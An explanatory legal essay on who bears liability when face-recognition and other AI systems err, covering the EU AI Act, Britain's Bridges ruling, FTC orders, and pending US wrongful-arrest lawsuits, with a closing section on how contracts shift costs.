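The EU's AI Act gives vendors and deployers duties that apply whether or not anyone is harmed. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include police face searches and many medical devices. The Act calls the company responsible for putting a system on the market the "provider". This is the vendor for a sealed product, and normally the downstream developer for a product built on someone else's model.

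The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to supply instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that affect it. "When appropriate", the instructions must also give the system's performance on specific groups and information about the training data. A vendor that reported only an overall average, concealing poor results on ceiling cameras, would break this rule. It wouldn't have to warn about the reflection, which nobody had foreseen. The instructions go to the deployer, so A might still need a court order to see them.

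Providers must also design the system so that people can oversee it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the deployer's staff must be able to understand the system's limits, overrule it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. For a face search, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under the Act, a country can exempt its police by law if it considers this two-person check disproportionate.

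A second check helps most if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each accepts 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, they both accept only 9%. If the same strong resemblance fools both of them, the figure could be close to 30%.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, assign trained staff, and make sure that the images they control suit the system's purpose. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. When police search recorded images, they must not make a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone. A court may have to decide whether a decision still rests on the match alone if an officer only glanced at the two photographs. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier say that responsibility for automation bias is divided asymmetrically between providers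 and deployers.

Six months is a short time to keep a log that may become evidence. Christopher Gatlin, an American who spent 17 months in jail after a face search, sued more than three years after his arrest. Under the EU rules, police must also document each search in the case file, but that record may not show what threshold or software version they used.

The Act also regulates what happens when one company builds on another's system. If a developer buys a general image classifier and turns it into a product that diagnoses pneumonia, the change of purpose makes the system high-risk and the developer becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, the original vendor must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the developer targeted access for testing. The vendor can avoid these obligations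 by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

A developer that builds a supplied model into a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the supplier about the information, technical access and help it needs. This requirement doesn't apply to models published under a free and open-source licence, unless they count as general-purpose AI models. A developer who downloads a free vision model may therefore have nobody to demand information from.

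These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as police face searches and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities, such as existing police face searches, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

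Authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of these rules, and the 2026 regulation extended these fines to the handover duties. Fines don't compensate victims, but a breach might help the patient in her claim, because the court must presume a defect if the rule was a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent her kind of injury.

### Britain: a duty to find out

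The leading British case, Bridges v South Wales Police (2020), concerned a force that couldn't examine its supplier's training data. The force had used the Japanese company NEC's live face recognition in Cardiff. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, argued that the cameras had probably scanned his face twice. The Court of Appeal ruled the use unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

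The court also found that the force had broken its equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes, because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. NEC had refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal its training data. The judges thought the refusal understandable, but held that it didn't release the force from a duty it couldn't delegate. They also held that having officers check each match before acting wasn't enough to meet the duty.

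The force had compared its alerts for men and women, but the system deleted the faces of people who triggered no alert. Without knowing how many men and women it had scanned, the force couldn't calculate how often it wrongly flagged each group. The court found that the force hadn't properly checked the software for bias, but it didn't find that the software was biased.

A police force can meet much of this duty without the vendor's confidential information by commissioning a test like the National Physical Laboratory's. Bridges doesn't settle what the duty requires after a test has found bias. The British police leaders who raised the threshold for database searches and then lowered it again could argue that they had weighed the bias against lost leads, but a court might find that they hadn't taken the bias seriously enough.

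Bridges won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but no compensation. A could sue the police for false imprisonment over his night in the cell. Under English law, this would be easier than a claim about the software, because he would have to prove only that the police detained him, not that the network was defective or the officer careless. The police would then have to justify the detention, which includes proving that they had reasonable grounds to suspect him.

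A claim against the vendor would be harder. Britain has strict liability for products, but the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is consulting on whether it should cover software and AI. According to The Legal 500, the consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027, with a final report expected in late 2027. Even if the law changes, it might cover physical injuries but not arrests, as in the EU. Northern Ireland has to implement the EU directive by the same deadline as the member states, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

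### The United States: two orders and a criminal appeal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has acted against both a deployer and a vendor of face recognition. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using the technology in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters without taking reasonable care to prevent false matches. According to the complaint, the company didn't test the system's accuracy before using it, used low-quality images and didn't track how often it was wrong. Staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl.

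One of Rite Aid's vendors had disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its contract. The FTC treated the disclaimer as a warning that Rite Aid had ignored. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled. The order banned it for five years from using face recognition for surveillance in its stores and required it to delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms developed from them.

A year later, the FTC brought a case against a vendor, IntelliVision, whose software is used in home security products. The company had advertised its face recognition as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that it had no adequate evidence for this, and that it had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it claimed. The final order, issued in January 2025, forbids misleading claims about accuracy or bias and requires competent testing to support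 any claims the company makes.

Both cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the allegations, and neither order compensated anyone. The case against IntelliVision concerned the claims it made, and a vendor can avoid that particular charge by promising nothing. Rite Aid was accused of using a system without finding out how well it worked, which a deployer can avoid only by testing.

A person accused of a crime needs information before any question of compensation arises. In State v. Arteaga (2023), New Jersey prosecutors had charged Francisco Arteaga with robbery after New York police ran a face search and witnesses picked him from a set of photographs. His lawyers asked which software the police had used, how often it made mistakes, how the analyst had edited the image and which other candidates it had returned. The trial judge refused to order disclosure, but the appeals court reversed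 because the defence needed the information to challenge the reliability of the search.

The ruling gave the defence much of what A would need. If other candidates had scores close to his, that would show how weak the evidence against him was. The court didn't find that the match was wrong or the software unreliable, and its ruling binds only New Jersey's lower courts.

### Three pending lawsuits

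American plaintiffs who blame the police for a wrongful arrest usually sue under federal civil rights law. They have to show that an officer arrested them without probable cause, and the officer may still be immune if the law wasn't clear at the time. A city is liable under that law only if the plaintiff connects the arrest to the city's policies or to a serious failure to train its staff. The plaintiffs in all three cases therefore focus on what the police knew about face recognition and how they used it.

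Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* describes Gatlin's case, the only one of the three to include the maker of the software. Two men attacked a security guard near St. Louis in 2020. Police used a blurry image, taken from above, of a man in a hood and a medical mask to search a database of custody photographs. The search returned Gatlin among the candidates, and nothing else pointed to him. The guard, who had a brain injury and a poor memory of the attack, first leaned towards another man in a photo line-up, then chose Gatlin after an officer prompted him. A judge later threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024.

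Gatlin alleges that the police investigated recklessly and that officers lacked proper training. In October 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the disputed claims to proceed. She had to assume that his factual allegations were true, so her ruling doesn't establish that anyone is liable.

In August 2026 Gatlin added Amazon Web Services as a defendant and alleged that its Rekognition software was defective. Amazon replied that its terms forbid police to use the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. It also said it doesn't know how the St. Louis police used the software, because it doesn't look at customers' content without their agreement. The court has yet to decide whether Amazon is liable.

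The software may have worked as designed, since a search without a match threshold returns someone even for a masked man in a blurry picture. Gatlin's lawyers could argue that a safe product would have rejected such an image or warned the user. Amazon's current guidance warns against blurry images and covered faces, but this doesn't show how the 2021 software handled them. An expert could test this by submitting the same image to the 2021 software, if a copy still exists.

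In Lipps v. Fargo, Angela Lipps is suing a Fargo detective and the city of Fargo for $10 million, but not Clearview AI, whose software matched her to a suspect, or the neighbouring city of West Fargo, which had licensed the software. Police arrested Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 for a bank theft in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away, and she spent six months in jail. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*, she alleges that the detective sought a warrant without confirming the match.

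The city's defence is that other agencies ran the searches and that its investigators also used other methods. It claims immunity and denies that the detective presented the match as a positive identification. It argues that any fault belongs to Lipps or to parties it doesn't control. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* adds that the city admits it had no written policy on face recognition and gave its officers no training in it. The admission could help Lipps, because a city can be liable for failing to train its officers. But Biometric Update thinks the city has a realistic chance of winning, since official guidance on using the technology carefully is not a legal duty.

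In Killinger v. Reno, a casino's software matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned. A Reno police officer arrested Killinger although his driving licence gave a different name. The officer suggested that someone at the licensing office might have helped Killinger get false papers. A detective who later watched video of the banned man concluded that the two were different people. Court records show that her superiors ordered her not to write a report calling the arrest wrongful.

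The casino has settled. Killinger's lawyers have asked the judge to rule without a trial that the city is liable, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. News coverage up to October 2026 reports no ruling on that request. Two civil rights groups supporting Killinger argue that officers hadn't learned that a similarity score isn't the probability of a correct identification.

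The casino's security director testified that about 10% of the software's results were false positives, whereas a former guard said up to half of the alerts during his shifts were wrong, some with similarity scores of 100%. A record of alerts and their outcomes could resolve this disagreement, if the casino kept one. Even the lower figure would have been a good reason to believe the licence.

### What contracts can and cannot shift

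Contracts between vendors and their customers can't determine what A or the patient is owed, but they strongly affect who ends up paying. Vendors commonly disclaim any promise of accuracy, cap what they will pay, forbid certain uses and require the customer to reimburse them for claims (an indemnity).

Suppose a court awards the patient €1 million, and the vendor's contract caps its liability to the developer at €50,000 and requires the developer to indemnify it for anything above that. If the patient sues the developer, it pays her €1 million, recovers at most €50,000 from the vendor and bears the rest. If she sues the vendor, the cap doesn't protect it, because the European Union's directive doesn't let contracts limit what an injured person can claim. The vendor pays her €1 million and then claims €950,000 from the developer. Each company's final share is the same whichever one she sues,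 unless the developer has gone bankrupt and the vendor bears the full €1 million.

The directive allows a manufacturer to agree in advance not to recover any of the compensation from the supplier of a defective component if that supplier is a small software company. The patient can still bring a claim against the supplier.

Disclaimers can be used against the customer who accepts them. Lipps's complaint cites vendors' warnings that police must confirm a match with other evidence. If the officers read such a warning, they could hardly claim they didn't know a match might be wrong. The warning doesn't necessarily clear the vendor either, since the vendor may still have concealed a defect that made false matches much more common than customers had reason to expect.

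A ban on certain uses works similarly. If St. Louis police broke Amazon's terms, Amazon may have a claim against its customer. Gatlin never agreed to those terms, so they can't take away his right to sue. They may still support Amazon's argument that it neither intended nor should have expected this use. The argument would be much weaker if Amazon knew that police departments routinely ignored the ban. Under the EU directive, courts must consider any reasonably foreseeable use, even one the contract forbids.

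Under the AI Act, however, a vendor's terms can remove a legal duty. A vendor that clearly rules out high-risk uses of its system doesn't have to help a developer who adapts it for such a use anyway. A developer should therefore read the terms before building a medical product on a general model.

Public duties are harder to shift to a vendor. South Wales Police couldn't pass its equality duty to NEC, and an indemnity wouldn't have made the force's use of the software lawful. Rite Aid's contract didn't protect it from the FTC. A police force could still get its vendor to reimburse any compensation it pays to A, but the force would remain accountable for the arrest.

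Contracts can also give deployers the information they need to meet these duties. A police force could require error rates for each group and type of camera, notice of every update, permission to publish its own tests, and access to the exact version it used if a case goes to court. The force has the most leverage before it signs, because a vendor that has already been paid has little reason to disclose weaknesses such as poor performance on images from ceiling cameras.
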